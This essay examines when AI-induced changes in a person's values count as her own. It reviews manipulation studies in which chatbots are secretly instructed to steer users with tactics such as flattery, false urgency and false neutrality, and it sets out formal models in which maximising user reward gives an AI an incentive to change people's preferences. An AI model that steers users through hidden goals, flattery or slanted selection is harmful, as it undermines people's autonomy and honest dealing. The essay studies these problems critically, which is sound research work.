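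Still, Mele's condition is useful because it is negative. It requires that a person's history be free of a certain kind of manipulation, not that she built her own character. An assistant knows very little about how a person came to love her sister or dislike the sea, but a negative condition lets it presume that such values are hers until it finds a specific reason for doubt.

Nomy Arpaly raises the opposite worry, that tests like Mele's rule out too many changes. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) quotes her remark that some ordinary conversions are "just as inexplicable to their possessors, just as uninvited" as Beth's. New parents sometimes report that their priorities changed over a weekend, and few of us would tell them that their love for the baby isn't theirs. Mele's exceptions cover many of these cases, since most parents chose to have a child or already held values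 that favored having one. They don't obviously cover a committed atheist who suddenly finds God. One can say either that his faith isn't yet his own or that an uninvited change can be legitimate, and the second seems closer to how people treat actual converts.

How a person acquired a value doesn't fully settle whether it is her own. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study it. Nothing is wrong with how she acquired the craving, but she no longer controls it when she later sees that the experiment is too dangerous, decides to stop, and can't. Being unable to give up a value can't be disqualifying in itself, however, or Martin Luther's convictions were not his own when he declared that he could do no other. Weimer's solution is that a person must be able to recognise evidence that calls for reconsidering the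 value, and to act on what she concludes. Luther meets this condition if good evidence that someone had forged the relevant passages of scripture would have made him reconsider.

This condition applies to old and new values alike. A meat-eater who can't take in any argument about animals fails it, and so does a vegetarian who can't consider a farmer's argument. The condition also shows what is wrong with the company in a way that Mele's test doesn't, because Mara can still respond to contrary evidence, but the company has arranged that she won't encounter any.

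### The objection from upbringing

Nobody chooses their first values. Mara's parents fed her meat before she could ask what it was. If a value is hers only when she agreed to whatever caused it, then neither her old appetite for meat nor her new conviction is hers, and neither is anything she might use to judge between them.

Daniel Dennett asked, as quoted by Information Philosopher, "How are we to distinguish between good education, dubious propaganda, and bad brainwashing?" The question is hard because teachers, like manipulators, design their dealings with children to produce a certain kind of person. A manipulator can also start before a person has a character, so it isn't enough to say that brainwashing overwrites a character while upbringing creates one. In a case of Mele's that Cyr retells, a goddess creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man who does exactly what she wants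 thirty years later, so she has no need to tamper with him afterwards and never does.

Michael McKenna thinks the origins of a person's values can't matter at the very beginning. In a passage Mele quotes, McKenna calls it "just dumb luck" what values small children start with. Mele answers with the case of Mickey, a nice little boy only just old enough to be responsible for anything. Manipulators give him the values of a little rascal overnight, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. He had already begun to learn from what happened when he was kind or unkind, so he had a small part in shaping his values, and the manipulators undid it. Mele's point applies to a child of five or six but not to an infant, and he offers no theory of how children begin to shape their own values.

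The most workable reply doesn't treat the origin of a person's values as decisive. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, a person needn't be the ultimate source of her values to be autonomous, but she must be able to assess them critically. On this view, indoctrination is an upbringing that takes away that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the intuition that such a person's "programmers" govern her. If two children grow up with the same faith, whether it is each child's own depends on whether that child could come to question it.

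They would have to question it using other things their parents taught them, so the critic is only partly satisfied. Nothing could satisfy him fully, because nobody can examine all her values without relying on some of them. People can examine their values a few at a time, and the ability to do this is a matter of degree. The reply is uncomfortable for an AI because it implies that the values Mara had before she met the AI have no special authority merely because they came first.

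### Steering the change oneself

Ammann's criterion is similar but concerns the process of change while it is happening. A change is legitimate to the extent that the person determined its course herself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel, the concert-goer in Ammann's jazz example, could have given up at any point. Elsa, who joined the cult, may have attended the first meeting freely, but she soon lost control of what followed. Ammann adds a third person, Finley, who had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplied a stream of jazz videos, and is now obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't seek out jazz either, and the system is designed to keep people watching. Ammann judges this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

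Mara directed the change herself when it came from arguments. She didn't direct how the farm work changed her, but she could have left any day. The flattery puts her close to Finley, though somewhat nearer to Elsa because she came to depend on the praise. She had no control over the change the accident caused. She could have cancelled the company's service whenever she liked, but being able to stop a change doesn't help someone much if they have no idea it is happening. The criterion therefore needs a condition about knowledge. Otherwise, it will allow any manipulation that a person could stop but isn't told about.

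Readers of Ammann's essay found other difficulties. One first proposed that any physical interference with the brain produces an illegitimate change, then thought of antidepressants. Perhaps it is enough that the patient takes them voluntarily. But if the drug unexpectedly caused psychosis, she surely wouldn't have determined that change, even though she took the pill freely.

The same reader raised a puzzle about self-binding. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He thinks of the good he could do with the money and takes it, which makes him slightly more willing to take the next. He chooses every pill and could stop after any of them, yet he ends up as a man his original self would have died to stop. To prevent this, he could sign a contract before the first pill that forbids his later self to take a second. But the contract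 would remove his later self's power to change course, which is part of what Ammann's criterion protects. Each self wants to decide, and the criterion doesn't settle which of them should. The same problem arises in practice when a person asks her assistant to ignore her if she ever wants to start gambling again.

Another reader objected that some changes are good even though the person couldn't have corrected their course, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. If someone welcomes the change now and would still welcome it knowing everything relevant, the reader argued, the lack of an exit shouldn't count against it. Ammann agrees that the criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. Ammann accepts this because the alternative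 is to rely on what a better-informed self would approve, and nobody knows what that self would say or even whether there is only one. An AI free to impose whatever it thinks people would endorse could do much more harm than one that misses some good changes. Giving up those changes seems reasonable for an AI but strange for the person on the bridge, who may simply have been lucky and whose change can be worth keeping even though an AI should not have caused it.

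Much ordinary change is also less deliberate than Daniel's. The reader with the antidepressants observed that people who join a new group at first pretend to hold its values and eventually do hold them. Nobody steers this, and most of us don't mind it. Ammann presents the criterion as a starting point and suggests testing it on parenting and education. Joining a group seems to be another case to test it on.

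### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox as the model of an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms because of what she can get, by a process she doesn't notice. Nobody manipulates the fox. He loses his desire for the grapes because he would be frustrated if he kept it.

Elster contrasts the fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, with someone who deliberately trains himself to want what is available, as a Stoic might. The Stoic knows what he is doing and tends to think better of what he has, while the fox thinks worse of what he can't have. If the fox would want the grapes again as soon as someone lowered the branch, he thought little of them only because he couldn't reach them, and his opinion is not evidence of their quality.

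None of Mara's five histories is like this, because in each she can get meat and chooses not to eat it. In a sixth, *the empty shelf*, meat becomes too expensive for her, and within the year she believes that eating it is wrong. She approves of the belief wholeheartedly. She can shed it, so it isn't compelled in Mele's sense. Christman's 1991 test handles this case better, because it excludes self-deception. The obvious step for an assistant is to find out whether she keeps the belief when the price falls.

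Checking whether a new preference survives the return of a lost option can mislead in both directions. A man who can no longer walk may come to love chess and find that he doesn't miss football. If he would go back to football after a cure, that hardly proves his love of chess was false. Other preferences survive the check because the person has adapted so thoroughly. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely turn down a university place at forty. Asking her to reflect may not help, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as her everyday ones. But an AI that discounts what poor or oppressed people say they want, because they would want something else if they were better off, treats them with a kind of contempt. It is better to offer the woman the place and let her refuse it than to decide for her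 what her refusal means.

An assistant that chooses which options people see can produce adaptive preferences without persuading anyone. If it stops suggesting restaurants that are hard to book, its user may gradually lose interest in them, and its records will show that she got what she wanted.

### When conversation is as powerful as brainwashing

The hard cases so far have not questioned the assumption that talking to someone is a mild thing to do. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks whether there is anything wrong with having a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with us, or with brainwashing people into obedience. Most of us object only to the brainwashing. But a sufficiently persuasive AI might be able to rewrite someone's goals during such a conversation, and then the two would be the same act. Armstrong notes that people have fallen in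 love in less than ten minutes, but admits that nobody knows how hard it would be for an AI to do this.

Current evidence falls far short of that. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested only modestly changed people's ratings of particular scenes. But Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on what today's AI can do. He argues that an AI can't infer the right answer from people's preferences, or even from their views about how their preferences should change. People approve of conversations because conversations have always been weak, and nobody asked them about powerful ones.

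Suppose Mara asks such an AI about eating meat. It is friendly and tells her nothing false, and ten minutes later she is a vegetarian for life. She approves of the change afterwards, so it passes Frankfurt's test. She also approved of the conversation in advance, since she asked for it. If she later reads the transcript, she finds a courteous discussion and no reason to feel alienated. That satisfies Christman's later test, though the AI could have made sure she would feel this way. She could have ended the conversation at any moment but never wanted to.

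Two of the tests can still be useful if they are made stricter. Mara's advance approval still means something if she knows how persuasive the conversation will be. Many people who would agree to discuss a topic would refuse to discuss it with something that will almost certainly decide what they think. Her power to change course also still matters if the process is slow enough for her to use it, with days between conversations and other people to talk to. Neither test is foolproof. For example, a persuasive AI could talk her into approving the conversation even when she knows how persuasive it will be.

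Mele's idea of bypassing holds up better than it first appears, but only with some repair. On the surface nothing bypassed Mara's judgement, since she followed every step. Whether she was exercising her judgement depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the same AI, with the opposite aim, could have sent her away in ten minutes a convinced defender of steak, then her own reasons didn't decide the matter. The AI's aim did, and her reasoning was merely the route it took. This resembles the requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the heading of responsiveness to reasons, that a self-governing person's motives should vary with the reasons there are. It has the advantage that no one has to trust Mara's account of herself, because developers can run the AI with both aims on comparable people. It would also catch the company, whose hired assistant would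 have sold her beef had a different firm been paying. (Current tests for manipulation by AI mostly use rougher working definitions.)

This standard makes demands on honest persuaders too. A brilliant teacher could perhaps have argued her students into either view. If she gives them the best case for each side, the outcome depends on them. If she argues for what she sincerely believes and always wins, her students' convictions depend on hers to a worrying degree, even if she is right about everything. Where neither view is correct, it is hard to say what Mara's conviction should depend on, apart from the rest of what she cares about.

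The table applies the tests as originally stated, or nearly so. "Approval before" means approval of the process, and "Yes" means the change would count as Mara's own.

| Test | Arguments | Farm | Flattery | Company | Injury | Empty shelf | Ten-minute talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval after (Frankfurt) | Yes, if no doubts remain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if she welcomes it | Yes | Yes |
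| Approval before | Yes | If she went to find out | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless she must know its strength |
| No resistance to how it developed (Christman, 1991) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not | No | Probably |
| No alienation on learning the history (Christman, later) | Yes | Yes | Depends on her reaction | Depends on her reaction | Depends on her reaction | Depends on her reaction | Yes |
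| No bypassing that leaves her stuck (Mele) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | No, unless older values support it | Yes | Unclear |
| Steered and correctable by her (Ammann) | Yes | Partly | Slightly | Only on paper | No | Slightly | Only on paper |
| Lasts when the option returns (Elster) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

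## How manipulation by AI is defined, measured and forbidden today

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot manipulates people needs something it can count in a transcript or a questionnaire, because it can't ask each user to reflect at length on how they formed their values. A regulator needs a rule that a court can apply.

Both usually start from the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that the person authentically endorses what they come to believe. The report, which draws on more than 100 experts, says researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. For example, one of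 its tables lists experiments on how well AI can manipulate people, including one in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, which the report calls "arguably beneficial persuasion". The experimenters measured how much people's beliefs changed, and this measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

### Manipulative means and their effects

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to make the distinction testable. They treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation influences people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for instance by exploiting a bias or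 misrepresenting the facts. This resembles Mele's idea of bypassing, but the influence must be deliberate.

On this definition, manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails. It does further harm if it changes her beliefs or actions in ways that harm her. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured manipulative tactics and their effects separately, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and food supplements. Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and marked it again. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one option. The instructions also included a list of manipulative tactics to use in half of these conversations, and a ban on deceiving the participant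 or inventing misinformation in the other half.

The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched to the promoted one, calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

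The chatbots also affected some of what people did. About 40% of those who had discussed a policy with either chatbot agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. Donations hardly differed.

The researchers had a second language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and casting doubt on other sources of information. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how many people they won over on policy. The tactics seem to have helped with supplements, where only the chatbot told to use them clearly beat the cards at changing people's minds. With investments, the tactics made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but not to change it.

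People changed their minds less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, heavier use of manipulative tactics didn't consistently go with larger effects, so a developer can't count a model's tactics to infer how much it changes people's minds.

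Measuring only the effects doesn't work either, because an honest chatbot with excellent arguments would also score highly. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive" efficacy. They also suggest that talking to the model may have helped people understand the funds better than the cards did, which would be a good reason to change an investment.

The count of tactics covers less than the definition it is based on. If rational persuasion requires transparent goals, neither chatbot was practising it, since both hid their goals. More than nine in ten replies from the chatbot without a list of tactics contained none of the eight tactics, but all of those replies served a secret goal.

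This design is close to the test suggested earlier for the ten-minute conversation, in which developers run the same AI with opposite aims on comparable people. The chatbot promoted the safe fund to some investors and the risky fund to others, and over 60% of those who initially opposed the promoted fund switched to it. If the chatbot did about equally well in both directions, many of these choices depended on its instructions rather than on the merits of the funds. We can't tell whether it did, because the figures pool the two directions. The cards also won over about a third of people, so one-sided information can persuade some people even without a conversation.

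### Lists of strategies

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides manipulation into 15 strategies. Some distort information, for example by fabricating facts or faking authority. Others exploit emotions through tactics such as flattery, false urgency, emotional blackmail and making the user dependent. The rest conceal aims, for example by bluffing or by posing as neutral while steering the user. A judge scores each strategy from 0 to 10, so a conversation can score up to 150.

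All the conversations were between AI models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played users with assigned weaknesses in 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, loneliness and career choices. Thirteen models, released between 2023 and spring 2026, each played the assistant for four exchanges. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it read both the assistant's replies and the private reasoning the assistant wrote before each one.

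Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine models. These four were among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4, which ranked second for general ability, scored lower, so more capable models are not always more manipulative. The most common strategies were flattery, false neutrality and pretending to agree while hiding another aim. In 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied the user's own experience or stubbornly defended an error the user had pointed out, which are the strategies a user would notice most easily.

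The judge also rated how well each simulated user kept an independent view. That rating fell as manipulation rose, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and scenario type. Emotional blackmail and fostering dependence were most strongly linked to lost independence. But the correlation is weak evidence of how real people would react, because the same judge produced both ratings from the same transcripts, and the simulated user's instructions gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant hit a weakness.

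The scores also don't show how often these models manipulate people in ordinary use. The researchers gave every assistant a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and told it never to mention the target. They told the judge that even slight signs count and that it should not "give 0 lightly". The benchmark compares how models behave when someone has set them up to steer a vulnerable person. That is useful to know when a firm like the one that sponsored Mara's assistant might do this.

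Yue and colleagues also told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first. Its average scores for emotional blackmail and fostering dependence dropped by more than a point each, but its scores for obfuscation and false neutrality rose. The researchers think the rise may reflect cautious wording rather than harm. If so, the list counts some ordinary caution as manipulation.

Judges also struggle to apply such lists. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the CogManip conversations, and their scores correlated with the AI judge's at only 0.46 after adjustment for each person's scoring habits. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include borderline cases. In a small sample of the borderline cases, experts agreed with the AI judge only slightly more than chance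 would predict, and with lay raters no more than chance. The disagreement that Bengio and colleagues describe among researchers also appears among people applying the same definition to the same sentence.

A list of strategies is best at catching manipulation that is visible in a single reply, such as an invented deadline or a fake expert, but it is bad at catching a slow shift made only of true statements. Suppose the firm that sells plant-based meat has Mara's assistant show her one accurate article a week about slaughterhouses, and never one about a well-run farm. After a year she has read fifty true articles and changed her mind. No reply contained a threat, a lie or a false deadline, so a search for the eight tactics would find nothing. CogManip does list false neutrality, but its judge detects it partly by reading the assistant's private plans. A model tuned to rank some articles above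 others may never write down a plan, and four exchanges are too few to reveal the pattern. An auditor would have to compare what Mara read over the year with what she could have read, or with what a beef producer's assistant would have chosen for her.

Lists can also flag legitimate persuasion. Most people would be glad for a doctor to frighten a smoker with accurate facts. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it invents or exaggerates a danger. That is sensible, but the judge must then know how dangerous smoking is. For a frightening description of a slaughterhouse, the judge must know what slaughterhouses are like, and perhaps also how much animal suffering matters, which is what Mara was trying to decide.

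### Real conversations

Experiments that give a chatbot a secret goal can't measure how often people's judgement goes astray when the chatbot has no such goal. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues focus on the user. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values, whether or not anyone intended this.

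A transcript rarely reveals what someone's own values are, so the researchers looked for conversations that could distort them. For value judgements, they looked for users handing moral questions over to the AI. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks what the AI thinks. In a moderate case, she regularly uses it as an arbiter of right and wrong, and in a severe one, she systematically lets it judge for her. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of the human labels they were checked against, although that is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

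In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, and about one in 70 had mild potential. The rates of severe potential were one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In a typical case, a user described a quarrel with her partner and asked whether she was in the wrong, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" without asking what she valued in a relationship. Users seldom pushed back.

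These users asked Claude for verdicts and got them. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliged. This doesn't fit the DeepMind study's definition of manipulation, because nobody deliberately circumvented anything. The users' values needn't have changed either. A woman who asks Claude whether to forgive her sister may adopt Claude's opinion only briefly, or she may be checking an opinion she already holds.

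The above-average approval of such conversations, mentioned earlier, comes from over 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and it held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was below average where the transcript suggested that a user had actually made a judgement or acted against her values. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still approved. The flattered Mara would probably approve too, since she has no regret to express, and her assistant's developer would see only that she was satisfied.

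### How long the effects last

None of this work measures lasting change in values. Akbulut and colleagues recorded people's positions and choices immediately after one conversation. CogManip used simulated users, who had no values to change. Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately and could not follow a person from one to the next, although they suspect that small distortions compound over time.

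The few longer follow-ups concern narrower things. The moral ratings that Teng and colleagues shifted had not returned to their earlier levels two weeks later. Bengio and colleagues report that belief in conspiracy theories dropped by about 16.5 percentage points after three exchanges, and that the drop was still there after two months. Conspiracy theories are beliefs about what happened, though, rather than values. To learn whether an assistant changes what people care about, researchers would have to follow users for a year or more, randomly vary the assistant, and ask about their values in several wordings. Withholding an assistant from a comparison group for that long would be difficult now that so many people use one.

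The evidence so far indicates only that chatbots with a hidden goal can change many people's stated positions, and some of their immediate choices, in a few minutes. We don't know whether these changes add up to new values or wear off. A developer can't treat a low score on these tests as proof that its assistant doesn't change people's values.

### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, distinguishes manipulation from legitimate influence mainly by the means used. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The document adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone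 wrong.

There is some evidence that disclosure can weaken manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Beliefs shifted 78% less towards that objective among people whose interface flagged manipulative tactics as they occurred and explained which hidden incentive they served. The "Sponsored" label in the e-book experiment barely helped, perhaps because it disclosed that someone had paid but not how the chatbot was influencing shoppers. The DISARM interface revealed tactics and incentives together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more, but it suggests that much of the influence depended on concealment, which is an assumption behind the constitution's check.

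That check works less well when the AI has nothing to conceal. A model that learned to flatter during training may sincerely regard its praise as kindness, so it would be comfortable explaining it. Other passages in the constitution address this unintended influence by asking Claude to avoid sycophancy and to avoid encouraging reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. These passages give Claude an aim, but they don't include a measure of whether users' values have shifted.

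OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, puts more weight on the goal. The December 2025 version says the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. This wording covers more than a list of tactics would, because choosing fifty true articles from one side is plainly selective emphasis. But an agenda "of its own" describes a scheming AI better than a sponsored one, which serves the firm's agenda, so the sponsored case falls mainly under the document's rules on honesty towards users. Flattery is not obviously an agenda either, but the Model Spec forbids it separately, telling the assistant to help users rather than flatter them or always agree.

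Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which is law, sets a much higher bar. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

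The words "or the effect" extend the ban to some influence that nobody intended, and according to the Act's preamble, a provider need not have meant to cause the harm. But the word "purposefully" suggests that some intent is required, and it is unclear how it applies to an assistant that learned to flatter in training. Akbulut and colleagues read the Act as defining manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. They chose a lower threshold for their own tests, partly because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, and partly because small harms to many individuals may amount to a large one for society.

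Article 5 probably does not cover Mara's case because of its harm condition. The company deceived her about why her assistant chose those recipes, and she made decisions she would not otherwise have made, but eating lentils for a year is not a significant harm. EU consumer law on hidden advertising would be more likely to help her. Article 5 also protects people's decisions rather than their values. If the company had changed what Mara cares about without leading her into any harmful decision, it would not have violated the ban, however thoroughly it had misled her.

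## Why satisfying people's preferences can reward changing them

An AI can have a reason to change what people value because its sponsor has a hidden goal or, less obviously, because its developers trained it to satisfy people. If people would be easier to satisfy with different preferences, an AI that maximises their satisfaction can do better by changing their preferences first.

### A signal the AI can push

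The simplest example is in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, an article from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An AI will later receive a signal from people. If the signal is 1, utility function U₁ scores the outcome, and if it is 2, U₂ does. The AI gains by forcing whichever signal selects the function that is easier to satisfy, even though the setup seems like a sensible way to wait and find out what people want.

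Suppose that in a month Mara will tell her assistant whether to plan a year of vegetarian meals or a year of meals with meat. If she says vegetarian, U₁ applies, and the best menu the assistant can arrange scores 10. If she says meat, U₂ applies, and the best menu scores only 6, because the butcher she likes doesn't deliver. Left alone, she has a 30% chance of choosing vegetarian meals, so an assistant that waits can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. If it can make sure the answer is vegetarian, and doing so subtracts 1 from its score, it gets 9. The score is the same whether the assistant gives Mara good arguments, flatters her, slants the wording of the question or falsifies her answer.

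Which way the assistant pushes Mara can even depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Adding 10 to every score in U₂ doesn't change its ranking of the meat menus, but the best of them now scores 16. Waiting is then worth 14.2, while securing the answer "meat" is worth 15 after a penalty of 1, so the assistant now gains by pushing her toward meat instead.

Arbital argues more generally that no signal from people is an infallible guide to what they want, because people make mistakes and some of the AI's actions interfere with the signal. Giving people a button to press when something goes wrong isn't enough, because some plans go wrong in ways nobody notices until it is too late, and others destroy the button or change the person who would press it.

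### A model of people who change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. At each step, the AI takes an action, and that action and the current state of the world determine the probability of each possible next state. A single reward function scores every step, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

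Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ. This covers anything about her that affects how she rates what the AI does, including her beliefs and moods. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could come to be in
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T, a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action
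- a reward function R for each cognitive state in Θ

Because T includes the person, the AI's actions can change her, and two versions of her can score the same step differently.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her at that moment. This keeps the model close to how developers train AI, but it means that a new belief, a bad mood and a new value can all appear as a new reward function, when an AI ought to tell them apart. The researchers agree that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, but they doubt that learning methods can fully separate the two.

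They call a setting *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions the AI should optimize. If the setting is unambiguous, the AI can follow the policy that is best according to all of them.

Their main example is Bob. An AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. These are his scores for each step:

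| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The best policy by natural Bob's scores is never to show him the content, even when he is a conspiracy theorist and wants it, while the best policy by converted Bob's scores is always to show it, even when he doesn't want it. No policy is best by both, so the setting is normatively ambiguous.

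To tell the AI what to do, a designer has to choose an objective, which specifies whose scores to add up. Write R(θ, t) for the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. There are n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The person begins in state θ₀ and ends in state θₙ. The table gives five objectives and their totals for Bob over three steps, if he starts in his natural state. (Carroll and colleagues examine three others, which use the AI's inaction as a baseline.)

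| Objective | What the AI maximises | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the sum of R(θₜ, t) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | the sum of R(θₙ, t) | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | the sum of R(θ₀, t) | −300 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the next step only | −100 at the first step | 10 at the first step |
| Privileged reward | the sum of R(θ*, t), for a chosen θ* | −300 if θ* is natural Bob, 300 if converted | 30 if θ* is natural Bob, −300 if converted |

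### Scoring each moment by the person at that moment

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. A recommender system maximises this reward if its developers train it to collect as many clicks as possible over a long period, since the user makes each click with the preferences she has at the time. A chatbot would have a similar objective if users rated every reply with a thumbs up or down and it was trained to maximise the total for the whole conversation.

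Showing Bob the content for n steps earns a total reward of −100 + 100(n − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10n. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps, they are 100 and 30, so the AI converts him, although he would have objected at the start.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. It covers settings with finitely many states, no randomness and two possible reward functions, where the AI can move the person from her original reward function to the other but never back. Suppose the AI can get a higher average score per step from the changed person, judging by her new reward function, than it could ever get from the original person, judging by her original one. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her. Any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every step afterwards.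 The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same.

The theorem doesn't show that real recommender systems have found such policies, because training may never discover a policy even if it is optimal. Carroll and colleagues say that many empirical questions about this remain open.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that the example only looks bad because its numbers are wrong. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer by supposing that natural Bob does this, and makes his penalty grow with the number of steps so that converting him never increases the total reward. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores until it does, and neither version of Bob has a reason to stop. As with Mara's menus, the problem is that real-time reward adds up the scores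 of different selves, and nothing guarantees that they use the same scale.

In another of their examples, the person never wants the influence. Before the change, she gives 5 to each step when the AI leaves her alone and 0 to each step when it influences her. Afterwards, she gives 25 and 20. Over four steps, leaving her alone earns 20 in real-time reward. Influencing her for three steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65, so the AI does that. Yet if either version of her scored all four steps, she would rate this policy 15 points below being left alone. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters might accept the result if the scores measured happiness, but in a system trained on clicks they measure clicks.

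An ordinary Markov decision process can replace the new model if the person's mind is treated as part of the state of the world. But the most natural reward function would then score each step by the person's state at the time, which is real-time reward again. Any other reward function requires the designer to decide which version of the person to judge by.

### Scoring everything by the person at the end

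Letting a person's final self score the whole experience gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate than real-time reward does. This objective seems reasonable because people often understand an experience better once it is over. A student may hate a course until the last week and then see what it was for. But converted Bob scores every step, including the one that converted him, so later steps don't have to make up for a low initial score. Even with only one step, showing him the content scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10.

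Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her later satisfaction, has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than continually urging them to eat well. So it helps her stop worrying and orders her fast food. Alice really does end up satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

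Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein defend a version of this standard, under which a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing the judgement. He would require people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Approval after a change is weak evidence that the change was someone's own, and it is even weaker when an AI is trained to obtain that approval, because the training rewards the AI for producing it.

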